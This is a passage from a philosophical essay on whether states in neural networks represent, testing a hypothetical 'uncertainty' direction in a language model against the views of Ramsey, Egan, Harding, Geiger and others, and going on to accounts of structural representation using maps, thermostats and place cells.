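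They therefore look to the network's internal organisation for further predictions. If monitoring is a separate process, it should rely at least partly on separate circuits, and damage to it should have different effects from damage to the process that answers questions. Damage to the answering process produces wrong answers, whereas damage to the monitoring process should leave the answers correct but make the model's confidence in them unreliable. If a single process did both jobs, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

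## Deciding what counts as added explanation

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its output for any text by multiplying and adding, and can do the same after changing any activation. No claim about what a state represents could predict the network's behaviour better than this arithmetic does.

An experiment might show that a representational claim fits the results better than one simple mechanistic rival, such as a detector for large activations. But those results also follow from the network's full arithmetic, so however well the experiment goes, a sceptic can account for them by adding more of that arithmetic to the mechanistic description.

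One reply is that explaining takes more than predicting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight of a network, can repeat any experiment exactly and can intervene wherever they like, yet still do not understand how the network works. On their view, an explanation compresses what it explains, as when an equation and starting conditions replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but does not help anyone understand the data. An explanation of a network must also match the steps by which the network reaches its output, not only the output.

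### Uncertainty or familiarity?

To see what a representational claim might add to an explanation, suppose a language model answers questions about people and places. Researchers find a direction in its hidden states along which activations are high just before the model hedges, for instance by writing that it is not sure. Call the value along this direction u. One researcher claims that u represents the model's own uncertainty. A colleague replies that u only tracks how unfamiliar the input is, since it is high for names that were rare in the training data.

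To make the first claim testable, the researcher asks the model each question many times, sets the hedges aside, and records the share pᵢ of replies that give each answer. The spread of the answers is their entropy:

U = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If the model always gives the same answer, U is 0. If it gives two answers equally often, U is 1, and if it gives four equally often, U is 2. The claim is that u represents something about another process in the same model, the one that produces the answers, so it is a claim about second-order representation. We can suppose that both descriptions fit on ordinary questions, because the model's answers vary more for obscure people than for famous ones.

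A representational claim might shorten the description of a model's behavior. The model's answers could vary because a name is obscure, the training texts disagreed, the question is ambiguous or the question calls for a long calculation. The model could respond by hedging, searching the web, working through the problem for longer or asking what the user meant. Listing every pairing of cause and response takes sixteen entries. If all four causes raise an internal variable u, and u drives all four responses, the description needs only eight entries, four linking the causes to u and four linking u to the responses.

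That saving comes from the wiring, however, and a mechanist can report that everything passes through u without saying what u is about. Describing u as "uncertainty" adds an account of what the four causes have in common, and therefore of what a fifth cause would have to be like. Yetman makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A description of the squirrel's neurons and muscles would be different for each set of conditions, while a description of its goal and its representation of the surroundings covers them all. Yetman also notes that a description can cover every case without explaining any of them, as "what happens, happens" does. If only obscure names raised u, "familiarity" would be the better short description, and "uncertainty" would lead researchers to expect effects of ambiguity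 that never appeared.

The two descriptions of u also lead to different predictions in new situations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in situations nobody has observed, including after further training. Suppose a prompt says that Tervin Oskald, an invented person, was born in Lisbon, then asks where he was born. The name is unfamiliar, but the model should give the same answer every time. So u should be high if it tracks how unfamiliar the name is, and low if it tracks uncertainty.

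The researchers can run a harder test by training the model further on a thousand documents about Oskald, half of which give his birthplace as Lisbon and half as Porto, and then asking the question without any help in the prompt. The name is now familiar, so u should fall if it tracks familiarity. But the model should answer with each city about half the time, which makes U about 1. If u tracks uncertainty, it should therefore stay high.

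Suppose u follows uncertainty in both tests. The sceptic can stop appealing to familiarity and say that u rises with the spread of the model's answers. This claim is as short as the claim that u represents the spread, and it makes the same predictions. Brevity and prediction can therefore show that uncertainty is the right variable to mention, but not that u represents it.

That leaves the explanation of success and failure. Suppose that u is low on some question although the model's answers vary widely, and that the model answers without hedging and is often wrong. Someone who holds only that u and U vary together would count this as an exception to the pattern, while someone who holds that u represents uncertainty would count it as a mistake. On the second view, u misrepresents the model as certain, and the model does what would be appropriate if it were certain. *Use and usability* (Baker,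 Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot hand that grasps at thin air. One can explain the error by finding an internal state that had the effect it would have had if an object had been there.

The sceptic can also reply here that training shaped the later layers to act on u in conditions where u and U went together, and that they did not go together on this question. This seems to explain the failure without reference to content. Philosophers disagree about whether it replaces the representational explanation or just states it in more detail.

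### A role in the mechanism or a gloss on it

Ramsey is a realist about representation, so he holds that whether u represents anything is a fact about the network, regardless of what researchers find convenient. By his standard, if u only makes hedging more likely, it is just a relay, however closely it tracks the model's uncertainty. Not everyone accepts this standard. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, reports that the philosopher Robert Rupert denies that a scientific notion of representation has to conform to the ordinary one.

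Sprevak accepts Ramsey's demand but thinks more states can meet it than Ramsey allows. Ramsey accepts that states in classical computational theories meet it. On these theories, a system draws conclusions about the world by examining an internal model of it, and its success would be mysterious if parts of the model did not stand for parts of the world. Sprevak replies that neuroscientists and connectionists explain success in the same way. Ramsey objects to detection as an account of what makes something a representation, but not as an account of what gives it content. A state could therefore get its content from what it detects and count as a representation because it helps explain why the system succeeds.

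On Sprevak's view, the link between u and hedging would hardly be enough. The case for representation would be stronger if the model combined u with an estimate of how bad a mistake would be, and used both to decide whether to look something up. A natural explanation of why those decisions tend to turn out well would mention what the two states stand for, but a sceptic can still explain this by mentioning only what the states vary with.

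Frances Egan thinks that the sceptic's explanation is complete, but that scientists may still talk of representation. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan starts with a device that adds. Its physical states map onto numbers so that the states mapped to 2 and 3 cause the state mapped to 5. A computational theory of such a device, or of part of a brain, specifies the mathematical function it computes, the algorithm, and the structures and processes involved. It also includes facts about the normal environment, such as which conditions reliably occur with which internal states. Egan calls this the theory proper and argues that it is enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it sometimes fails.

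Egan treats claims about what a state represents as part of a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability that scientists set out to explain. A gloss also helps them follow the flow of information, and it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet. It must fit the facts. Nobody could justify interpreting a state as representing stock prices unless it tracked the market. But the facts usually allow more than one interpretation. The cell that makes a frog strike responds to flies, to frog food and to small dark moving things, which in the frog's surroundings are mostly the same objects. A scientist interested in the frog's place in its environment might say that the cell represents flies, while one interested in how the frog's vision works might say that it represents small dark moving things.

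Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, also applies this to error. Attributing content lets a theorist sort a mechanism's runs into accurate and mistaken ones, but its states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. So when u is low and the model's answers vary, nothing in the theory proper marks u as wrong. A researcher who wants to know when to trust the model could gloss u as uncertainty and call the case a mistake. Another who studies the effects of training data could gloss the same state as familiarity and, if the name was common, call u accurate. Both researchers could be right for their purposes, as long as u varied with both uncertainty and familiarity.

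A commenter on Egan's precis objected that interpretation comes in much earlier, because describing something as a mechanism for catching prey already interprets it and determines which correlations a scientist looks for. Egan replied that scientists do describe the ability they want to explain in terms of what the animal perceives or knows, but that the explanation itself need not use those terms. The objection has some force for u, since grouping hedging, searching and asking for clarification as ways of coping with uncertainty already interprets the model's behaviour. That doesn't mean the account of how u produces this behaviour has to mention content.

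Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can be both a realist about the vehicles of representation and a pragmatist about their content. They also suspect that treating content as a gloss is a way to avoid explaining it in natural terms. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that content depends partly on theorists' interests, which is a substantive claim, and that glosses accompany theories throughout science.

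Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. A fictionalist would treat "u represents the model's uncertainty" as a useful pretence, like talk about what Sherlock Holmes did. This lets us keep the convenient language without saying what makes it true. But a pretence can't explain why the model hedges at the right moments, so the fictionalist has to explain that by the underlying correlations and causes.

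The choice between Ramsey and Egan matters for the claim that a network represents itself. If Egan is right, the claim summarizes what u varies with and what it does, in words chosen to suit a purpose. The claim can be well or badly supported, but no experiment could establish it in Ramsey's stronger sense.

### Is the challenge too easy to meet?

Klein and Clutton, in *What Is the Job of the Job Description Challenge?*, argue that much of the recent debate concerns versions of the challenge that are not worth answering. They distinguish esoteric semantics, which concerns how a representation relates to the world, from exoteric semantics, which concerns what representations mean within a computational framework. This gives three ways to look to cognitive science for an answer to Ramsey. Two make the challenge trivial, because the answer they give is uninteresting. The third concerns how the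 two kinds of semantics interact. Its answers come case by case, and in some cases the challenge is met.

The state u illustrates the distinction. A researcher could measure whether u varies with the spread of the model's answers, and separately find that later layers compare u with a threshold, as if it were a quantity of doubt. Each finding is easy to interpret on its own, but a researcher could infer little about one from the other. It would be more interesting to learn that the threshold works because of what u varies with. For instance, the threshold might be near the point where the model's answers become too unreliable to give without a warning. If Klein and Clutton are right, researchers would have to look for such findings state by state, and nobody should expect a general verdict on whether networks represent themselves.

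Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, asks instead when scientists call something a representation and what they gain by it. Akagi argues that they do so only when they see the system as an organism. They attribute goals and behaviours to it, and believe that its internal mechanisms produce the behaviours and that the behaviours serve the goals. A state of such a mechanism then represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, is a borderline case, because people differ in how seriously they take its goals. A gun's firing pin represents nothing on this account, because few people see a gun as having goals of its own.

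Akagi explains the purpose of the practice with an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Both descriptions are true, but only one gives the point of the action. In the same way, cells in the visual cortex detect edges and consume glucose, and we talk of representation to pick out the description that shows what the cells contribute to the animal's goals.

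Most people find it easy to see a chatbot as an organism in this sense, because it answers in sentences and appears to want to help. They might therefore call u a representation in a chatbot and call the same circuit a threshold in a program that sorts invoices. Akagi also requires contents to be relevant to the system's goals. For a model that people see as trying to answer correctly, this requirement probably favours uncertainty over familiarity as the content, even if the two always occur together. Akagi says the account describes when people ascribe representations and leaves open whether the ascriptions are true. The account still gives a reason to be wary of how natural the claim sounds when the system is a chatbot.

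### Criteria that researchers can apply to a network

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding includes the last criterion because researchers often want to explain failures. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model can represent a word's part of speech and get it wrong.

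Harding turns the criteria into experiments with probes. To test whether the system uses the information, a researcher removes it from the activations, changes as little else as possible, and checks whether the system does worse at its task. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects activations that carry the wrong value and checks whether the system does better. For example, if u was low on a question where the model's answers varied, raising u should make the model hedge.

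The bimetallic strip in a thermostat seems to pass all three criteria. It passes the first two for much the same reasons that it seemed to meet Yetman's conditions. It seems to pass the third because a match held near the strip would bend it and switch off the furnace in a cold room, and cooling the strip would correct the error. One could object that the strip fails the second criterion because using information takes more than depending on a state that carries it, but meeting Ramsey's challenge requires spelling out that extra requirement. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

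Others dispute the criterion of misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares its criteria with Harding's and treats misrepresentation as redundant for its own topic, the states by which a model might represent statements as true or false. Yetman argues that misrepresentation does not explain failure by itself. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who stays on the highways, and a perfect map will mislead someone who holds it upside down. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, when a map should help to explain trips between any two points in the city. This objection suggests a check on u. If u helps explain when the model hedges about birthplaces but not when it hedges about dates or sums, "the model's own uncertainty" is too broad a description of u.

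Baker and colleagues are more tolerant. They distinguish three ways in which neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation", and do not rank them because each suits some kinds of research. The table applies all three to u and to the thermostat.

| Notion of representation | What it takes for u to represent uncertainty | Does the strip qualify? | Can the state be wrong? |
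|---|---|---|---|
| Information | u varies with the spread of the model's answers | Yes | No |
| Usable | The information matters for a goal, and a simple decoder can extract it | Yes | Yes, relative to the chosen goal |
| Used | u affects later processing or behaviour | Yes | Yes, if it acts as if the answers varied when they do not |

In the first sense, u represents uncertainty, familiarity and anything else it reliably varies with, so the claim that it represents the model's uncertainty is true but not very informative. In the second, the researcher's choice of goal helps to decide what counts as an error. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with electrical outlets that look like faces. One could say that a brain area that responds to both faces and outlets correctly represents "face or outlet". Saying that it misrepresents an outlet requires assuming that its job is to find other people.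 In the third sense, interventions can show that a state makes a difference, but Baker and colleagues warn that this does not establish what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which cells make a frog strike at prey but still disagree about what those cells represent.

### Content from a role in a higher-level model

Geiger and colleagues propose that the content of a state follows from its role in a simpler causal model of the whole system. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for working out each variable from others. A high-level model H is an abstraction of a network L if one can translate states of the network with a function τ, and interventions on it with a function ω, so that for every intervention i that has a translation

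τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In other words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model with it.

Their example is a task in which someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. Two matching pairs count as the same, and so do two mismatched pairs. In the high-level model, one variable records whether the first pair match, another, B₂, records whether the second pair match, and the output compares the two. Suppose the second pair are faces, with numbers x₃ and x₄ standing for their expressions. A small network handles them with two hidden units:

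h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Both units are 0 if the expressions are the same, and exactly one is above 0 if they differ. The equality of the two units therefore serves as B₂, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that the units together represent whether the faces show the same expression. In trained networks, the variables rarely correspond to particular units. In one network that had learned this task, researchers found the simple model only after rotating the space of activations.

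Their account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, which the variables in between inherit. The network's uncertainty is not one of its inputs, so a claim about self-representation needs something more. The high-level model would have to include a variable for the spread of the network's answers, located in the process that produces them, with an arrow from it to u. If the arrows to u came directly from features of the question, such as the rarity of a name, u would respond to signs that the network is likely to be uncertain, not to the uncertainty itself. An experimenter could try to tell these apart by making a second answer more available inside the network without changing the text, and checking whether u rises. As with Steinmetz Yalon's injections of false answers, it would be hard to do this without also changing how familiar the name seems.

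The absorption difficulty returns when the fit is imperfect. Suppose a network matches the simple model except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair. But the network perfectly fits another high-level model, identical except for a special rule for that pair, and makes no error on that model. Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation therefore depends on preferring some models to others that fit better. We might prefer the simpler model because it predicts more, or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it. The same choice would arise for u if it stayed low on questions about capital cities, however much the model's answers varied. Someone could say that u misrepresents the model's uncertainty about capitals, or that it correctly represents uncertainty about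 everything else.

A researcher who is free to choose any translation, however complicated, risks finding an uncertainty monitor in almost any model that hedges at the right times. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and others (2025), which shows that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, practically any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for it that would fit inside the network. Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm, but they deny that this explains much. To decide whether the algorithm is explanatory, they consider whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. They cite Huang and others (2025), who located causal variables using only linear translations and could then predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices given in an unexpected currency.

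A detector can have a role of this kind. In a causal model of the thermostat, the bimetallic strip is the variable between the room's temperature and the furnace, so its content would be that the room is warm or cold. An engineer can still explain how the thermostat works without that label.

### States that direct behaviour

All these criteria are for states that describe how things are, whereas Ward considers states that direct what a system does, such as intentions and motor commands. Ramsey's worry about detectors also applies to what Ward calls triggers, which are states that reliably bring about a specific behaviour. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but the firing does not represent the command to contract. Similarly, the heart pumps blood, which distributes oxygen, but the pumping does not represent a command to distribute it.

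On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. Activity in the premotor cortex can make a monkey grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object and on any injury. Saying that this activity represents grasping helps explain why the monkey succeeds under these varied conditions. The state need not have produced more than one movement, as long as it would have if circumstances had required it. Its contribution must also be specific, so that small changes in the state make small differences to the outcome. Activity that keeps the body balanced contributes to throwing a ball, but it does not represent throwing, because it contributes to almost every other action too.

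Of these requirements, the thermostat's strip clearly fails only this one, because it can regulate the room's temperature only by switching the furnace. The state u also fails if it only raises the probability of the words "I'm not sure". It might pass if it led the model to search the web when a search tool was available, ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and hedge when neither would help, since all three keep the model from giving an answer it can't support. But the content would then be directive, something like "avoid an unsupported answer", and a state can direct a model to do that without representing the model as uncertain.

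According to Ward, both kinds of representation help a system keep something constant while other things vary. For a descriptive state, the constancy is in what causes it. The state should respond to the same condition under different appearances, as someone can recognise a bagel in dim light or half hidden by a napkin. Many philosophers also require that the state be decouplable, meaning that it can function while its target is not acting on it, as when someone imagines a bagel. To support the claim about uncertainty, u would therefore have to respond in the same way whether the model's answers varied because of an obscure name, conflicting sources or a hard calculation. The claim would be stronger if the model could also use u to plan for questions it had not yet tried to answer.

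How much Ward's requirement excludes depends on how finely one divides behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those count as different behaviours, the heart has more than one way to move blood and may represent a command after all. Similarly, someone could count hedging in English and hedging in French as two behaviours and declare u a representation. Ward suggests two replies. One is to count behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different, though Ward admits this could be circular. The other is to let the purpose of the explanation decide. Whether u is a representation would then depend partly on what a researcher wants to explain.

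## Structural similarity as the job a representation does

Ramsey denies that detectors function as representations, but he thinks some other internal states do. One of his examples, which Morgan describes, is a toy car that steers itself along an S-shaped road using an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and steers the wheels, so the car turns left and right where the road does. Although nobody reads the groove, it seems natural to explain how the car stays on the road by saying that the groove stands in for the road, and this explanation works only because the two have the same shape.

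The groove is a simple structural representation. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, explained that such representations are useful because they share a structure with their targets, so one can draw conclusions about the target by reasoning about the representation. For example, someone can learn how far apart two towns are by measuring a map with a ruler. Many philosophers now think this use gives structural representations a job that detectors lack.

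### What it takes for two structures to match

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that follows Nicholas Shea's. Take a set of vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on, with a relation V that holds between some of them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H. The two sets correspond structurally if a function f takes each vehicle to one of those things in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles,

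V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

On a road map, the vehicles are dots, and f takes each dot to a town. V could be "is further left than" and H "is further west than". V and H can also be different kinds of relation, as on a sea chart, where darker blue may correspond to deeper water.

Definitions vary in how complete the match has to be. In an isomorphism, f pairs the elements one to one, with none left over. In a looser match, a homomorphism, f may map several elements to the same one. Facchin uses a definition that requires only some features of the vehicle, and some relations among them, to match the target's one to one.

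Under any of these definitions, matches are very common. Morgan points out that a map of the New York subway may match the connections among some group of neurons in your brain, but it doesn't represent them. Matching is also symmetric, so a city matches its map as much as the map matches the city, but only the map represents anything. An account of structural representation therefore has to cover what a system does with the match.

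### Gładziejewski's four conditions

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski based his account on what people do with ordinary maps. Facchin considers it the most demanding account available and states it as four conditions. A vehicle V in a system S is a structural representation of a target T only if

- V and T are structurally similar,
- S exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards T,
- V is decouplable from T, and
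- S can detect errors in V.

The condition about guiding action rules out the stray matches. The subway map represents the subway, rather than other things it happens to resemble, because travellers use it to get around the subway. The condition also explains why the subway does not represent the map, since nobody uses the subway to get around the map. To meet it, a system must be sensitive to the relations among the parts of V, and those relations must correspond to features of T that matter to what the system is doing.

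Gładziejewski distinguishes two degrees of decoupling. V is weakly decoupled from T when no causal chain runs from T to both V and the part of S that uses V. It is strongly decoupled when T has no causal contact with S at all, as when someone at home plans a walk through a city they have never visited. Ramsey requires less. The bends in the road never act on the toy car's groove, but Morgan notes that the groove can't be used offline, because it steers only while the car is rolling.

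The condition about error also comes from the example of maps, since travellers who keep getting lost can work out that their map is wrong. Facchin finds little to justify the condition except that it rules out trivial cases. Travellers can also get lost by misreading an accurate map, so a system that notices its own failures has not necessarily detected an error in V.

### Whether similarity causes success

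According to *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017), a system exploits a similarity if its success causally depends on that similarity. The paper takes its idea of causal dependence from the philosopher James Woodward. X is causally relevant to Y if, in some background conditions, an intervention on X alone would change Y. Here X is how closely the vehicle matches the target, and Y is how well the system does its job, for instance how often a rat finds the food in a maze.

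An obvious objection is that an experimenter can change a similarity only by changing the vehicle or the target. It would then seem simpler to say that the vehicle's structure causes the success, and to leave similarity out.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses what a system does with whether it succeeds. An invented example illustrates the difference. Four places, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight road at 0, 2, 5 and 9 kilometres. A planning program has a map with four marks at the corresponding positions, and it answers questions like "which of these two places is nearer to this third?" by comparing distances on the map. Any of the four places can be the third, and each leaves three pairs to compare, so there are 12 questions. With an accurate map, the program answers all 12 correctly.

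Now someone swaps the marks for B and C. If a user asks whether A or D is nearer to B, the planner compares 5 with 4 and answers D, although A is really 2 kilometres from B and D is 7. The table lists the other places in order of distance from each starting point.

| Starting from | Nearest to farthest on the road | Nearest to farthest on the swapped map | Correct answers out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
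| A | B, C, D | C, B, D | 2 |
| B | A, C, D | C, D, A | 1 |
| C | B, D, A | A, B, D | 1 |
| D | C, B, A | B, C, A | 2 |

The planner's score has fallen from 12 to 6. Suppose the experimenter leaves the swapped map alone and rearranges the world to match it, so that B now lies at 5 kilometres and C at 2. The planner gives the same answers, and all 12 are now correct. With the original map, it would now score 6.

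| | Original road | Rearranged road |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | 12 | 6 |
| Swapped map | 6 | 12 |

Someone who knows which map the planner has can predict its answers, but predicting its score requires knowing whether the map matches the road. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make this point with two of Woodward's requirements for a causal relation. It should be systematic, so that particular values of X go with particular values of Y, and it should be stable as circumstances change. The relation between similarity and success meets both requirements, but the relation between the vehicle's structure and success meets neither, because the same change to a map can help on one road and harm on another.

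A closer match helps only up to a point. If the mark for D moves from 9 to 12 on the original map, the planner gets one question wrong, whether A or D is nearer to C. But it makes no mistakes as long as the mark stays between 8 and 10, so placing it at exactly 9 doesn't improve its answers. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect the same of real systems, where a very detailed model can also take too many resources to use or fit chance patterns in the data.

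Gładziejewski and Miłkowski apply their argument to rats. Place cells, which are neurons in a rat's hippocampus, each fire mostly when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for nearby spots tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. They imagine an experimenter who distorts this pattern by a known amount after the rat has learned a maze. If the rat exploits the match, its ability to find food should decline in proportion to the distortion.

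The planner's success seems to depend on the map and the road together, with "similarity" being only a name for how they combine. One could object to the term for that reason, but it is useful because it lets someone predict the score for a map and a road that nobody has yet tried together.

More seriously, a match can cause success in things that represent nothing. A key opens a lock only if its cuts match the pins inside, and if someone changes both in the same way, the key still works. Facchin makes this objection with the firing pin of a gun. The less closely the pin's position corresponds to the trigger's, the more the gun fires at random, so the correspondence is causally relevant to the gun's success. Yet few people would conclude that guns represent their triggers. Facchin also mentions optimistic beliefs, which are representations even though they sometimes help people because they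 are inaccurate.

The interventionist argument therefore explains what it is to exploit a similarity but does not show that everything that exploits one contains a representation. The key fails Gładziejewski's decoupling condition because it works only in the lock.

### Detectors match their targets too

To answer Ramsey, an account of structural representation also has to exclude detectors, and Morgan argues that it can't. The strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so relations among its possible shapes match relations among temperatures. Every instrument that varies in proportion to some quantity has this kind of match, which makes measurement possible.

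Morgan extends the point to detectors with only two states. A car's fuel gauge has many positions and its oil light is either on or off, but one could turn a gauge into an on-off device by gradually reducing its number of positions. Morgan sees no stage at which it would stop matching its target. The oil light makes fewer distinctions, which limits what it can express but does not affect whether it represents. Facchin and Artiga attribute a similar view to the philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro, who think structural representations and detectors differ only in degree.

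Morgan also compares the theories behind the two notions. According to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, a process in the brain represents something if it is homomorphic to that thing, causal relations between the two maintain the homomorphism, and the process guides behaviour towards the thing. Dretske's theory also requires a reliable response that the system uses. Such a response involves a homomorphism, so Morgan concludes that the two theories count the same states as representations.

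Both theories count the circadian clock as a representation. The clock is a biochemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun, and both plants and animals have one. Ramsey told Morgan that a plant's clock might be a structural representation, since what matters is that the plant uses it as a stand-in. Ramsey can accept this because he never claimed that only minds contain structural representations. He would find it harder to accept that thermostats contain them, because he uses the thermostat as an example of something that is not a representation.

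### Scrambled strips and satellite navigation

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that detectors resemble their targets but deny that the resemblance helps detectors function. They imagine a thermostat whose strip has a shape at 33°C that is closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C, so the order of the shapes no longer matches the order of the temperatures. The thermostat still works as well as ever if 33°C produces its own distinctive shape and that shape puts the furnace in the right state.

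This kind of scrambling makes half of the planner's answers wrong. After the swap, the mark for B still stands for B and the mark for C still stands for C, but the planner relies on the distances between marks. It would score just as well with a list of the 12 correct answers in place of its map, but an error in the list would spoil only one answer. Moving the mark for B from 2 to 8 on the map spoils five, and one can predict which five by subtracting positions. An experimenter who could not see inside the planner might use this pattern of errors to find out whether it contained a map or a list.

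The thermostat example shows only that a thermostat could work without an orderly match between temperature and the strip's bend, although real ones usually rely on it. In an ordinary thermostat, a single contact at a fixed position switches the furnace, which works only because warmer air always bends the strip further. A scrambled strip would ruin this thermostat unless someone rewired it so that each shape had its own connection to the furnace.

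Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also argue that detectors and structural representations differ in what controls the system. They compare two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other is a stranger who follows satellite navigation. The city controls the first person's choices, whereas the second person's choices depend largely on a stored map and what the device computes from it.

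On this view, the environment controls a detector, while a structural representation gives the system an internal source of control. A system with a structural representation can plan a journey for next month or consider a route it will never take, although a detector would have nothing to respond to. The system may still need detectors to correct its model, just as satellite navigation needs a signal to locate the traveller. To count as a structural representation, the internal process must also resemble the way events would unfold, and the system's success must depend on this resemblance.

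Circadian clocks make it hard to separate detectors from structural representations. Artiga points out that they can keep good time for days without external input. Anyone who classes them as detectors has to accept that some detectors have an internal source of control, while classing them as structural representations means accepting that plants have such representations, as Ramsey is willing to do.

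### Vervet calls and a similarity in timing

Shea excludes unused matches in a different way, by holding that a system exploits a structure only if it is sensitive to the relations among its vehicles. In an example that Facchin discusses, vervet monkeys have three alarm calls for three kinds of predator. Suppose that the taller the predator, the higher the pitch of the call. The calls then match the predators structurally, but the monkeys do not use this match, because their response to each call does not depend on whether it is higher or lower than the others. The ordinary thermostat also fails Shea's test, because its contact responds only to the current shape of the strip and not to how that shape relates to others.

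Facchin replied that every working detector depends on a similarity in timing. If three predators appear one after another, the corresponding calls must come in the same order and at the same intervals, or monkeys will die. Likewise, if the strip's shapes came in a different order from the temperatures, the strip would sometimes have the wrong shape for the current temperature, and the furnace would respond wrongly.

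Facchin gives a general argument for this. Suppose that no relation in time held between the states of a detector and the states of its target. When the detector was in some state v, the target could then be in any state t at all, so that

P(t | v) = P(t)

On Dretske's definition, v would then indicate nothing about the target, so something with no similarity in timing would not be a detector.

This argument seems to show that the similarity always accompanies detection, but not that the system exploits it. If each call comes when its predator is there, the calls will come in the same order as the predators, and changing that order would make some calls wrong. In the planner, by contrast, an experimenter can change the distances between marks without changing which place each mark stands for. Nor does the match in order and intervals protect the monkeys. If every call came ten minutes late,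 the calls would still match the predators in both respects but would be useless.

Facchin also argued, with examples from robotics, that some detectors meet Gładziejewski's other conditions. Harvey and others evolved a robot's network to track a moving target. When the target was out of sight, the robot spun round to search for it. The search began with noise in a touch detector that fed its output back into itself, so a detector started the behaviour while the robot had no contact with its target. Bovet built another robot, with units that responded to the mismatch between the sensory input it received and the input it should have received, given the state of its other senses and its motors. This mismatch drove the robot's movements, and Facchin counts it as an error that the robot could detect.

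Facchin used an imaginary smoke alarm to make the conclusion intuitive. Smoke rises to the ceiling and deflects a beam of light onto a sensor, which closes a switch that powers the alarm. Fires in this building also produce heavy toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the sensor. An engineer puts a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, between the switch and the alarm. A longer fire leaves more charge in the capacitor and more fumes in the building, so the alarm keeps ringing after the fire for about as long as the fumes remain.

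The capacitor's charge falls as the fumes clear, the alarm works only if the charge changes with the fumes, and the fumes never act on the device. To let the device detect its errors, the engineer adds a timer that turns the alarm off unless a second sensor registers heat, because an alarm without heat is probably false. Facchin concluded that the capacitor meets all four conditions but is still just a battery that keeps a bell ringing. If that is right, a state can meet Gładziejewski's conditions and still fail the job description challenge.

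### Artiga's dilemma

Artiga thinks the two sides have partly been arguing about different things, because there are several ways to exploit a structural match. The table lists five readings of "exploit", from least to most strict, with a mechanism that satisfies each.

| What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Use vehicles that occur at the right times thanks to the match | A cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when it picks up a bat's ultrasound |
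| Use relations among the vehicles as well | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Contain a part that responds to those relations | Neurons that react when other cells fire in step, which may mark a colour and a shape as belonging to one object |
| Perform various mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect that compares a stored view of a feeding site with what it sees now |
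| Do all this offline | A rat whose place cells run through a route before it sets out |

Artiga suggests testing whether a system uses the relations by weakening the match between relations and checking whether the system does worse. Suppose the cricket's cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and an injection raises this to 100 times. If the cell still switches on at the right moments, the cricket will escape from bats as often as before, so its escape does not depend on the relation between the two firing rates.

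The bee passes the test. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to link pink with nectar, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn to link yellow with nectar. Only the yellow link corresponds to a lasting causal connection in the world, so the garden bees will do worse once the paint is gone. The bee's success therefore depends on a relation between its vehicles, although the mechanism may be no more than two connected detectors.

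On the looser readings, structural representations include detectors or things very like them. The stricter readings exclude detectors, but only by adding features that might explain by themselves why a mechanism seems to represent. Offline use is the clearest example, since most people would say that an animal that can reason about absent things has representations, whatever else is true of it. Artiga grants that structural similarity helps cause success, but doubts that it makes a mechanism a representation. Artiga also doubts that the added features regularly occur together. If they don't, a definition that combines them would not pick out a natural category.

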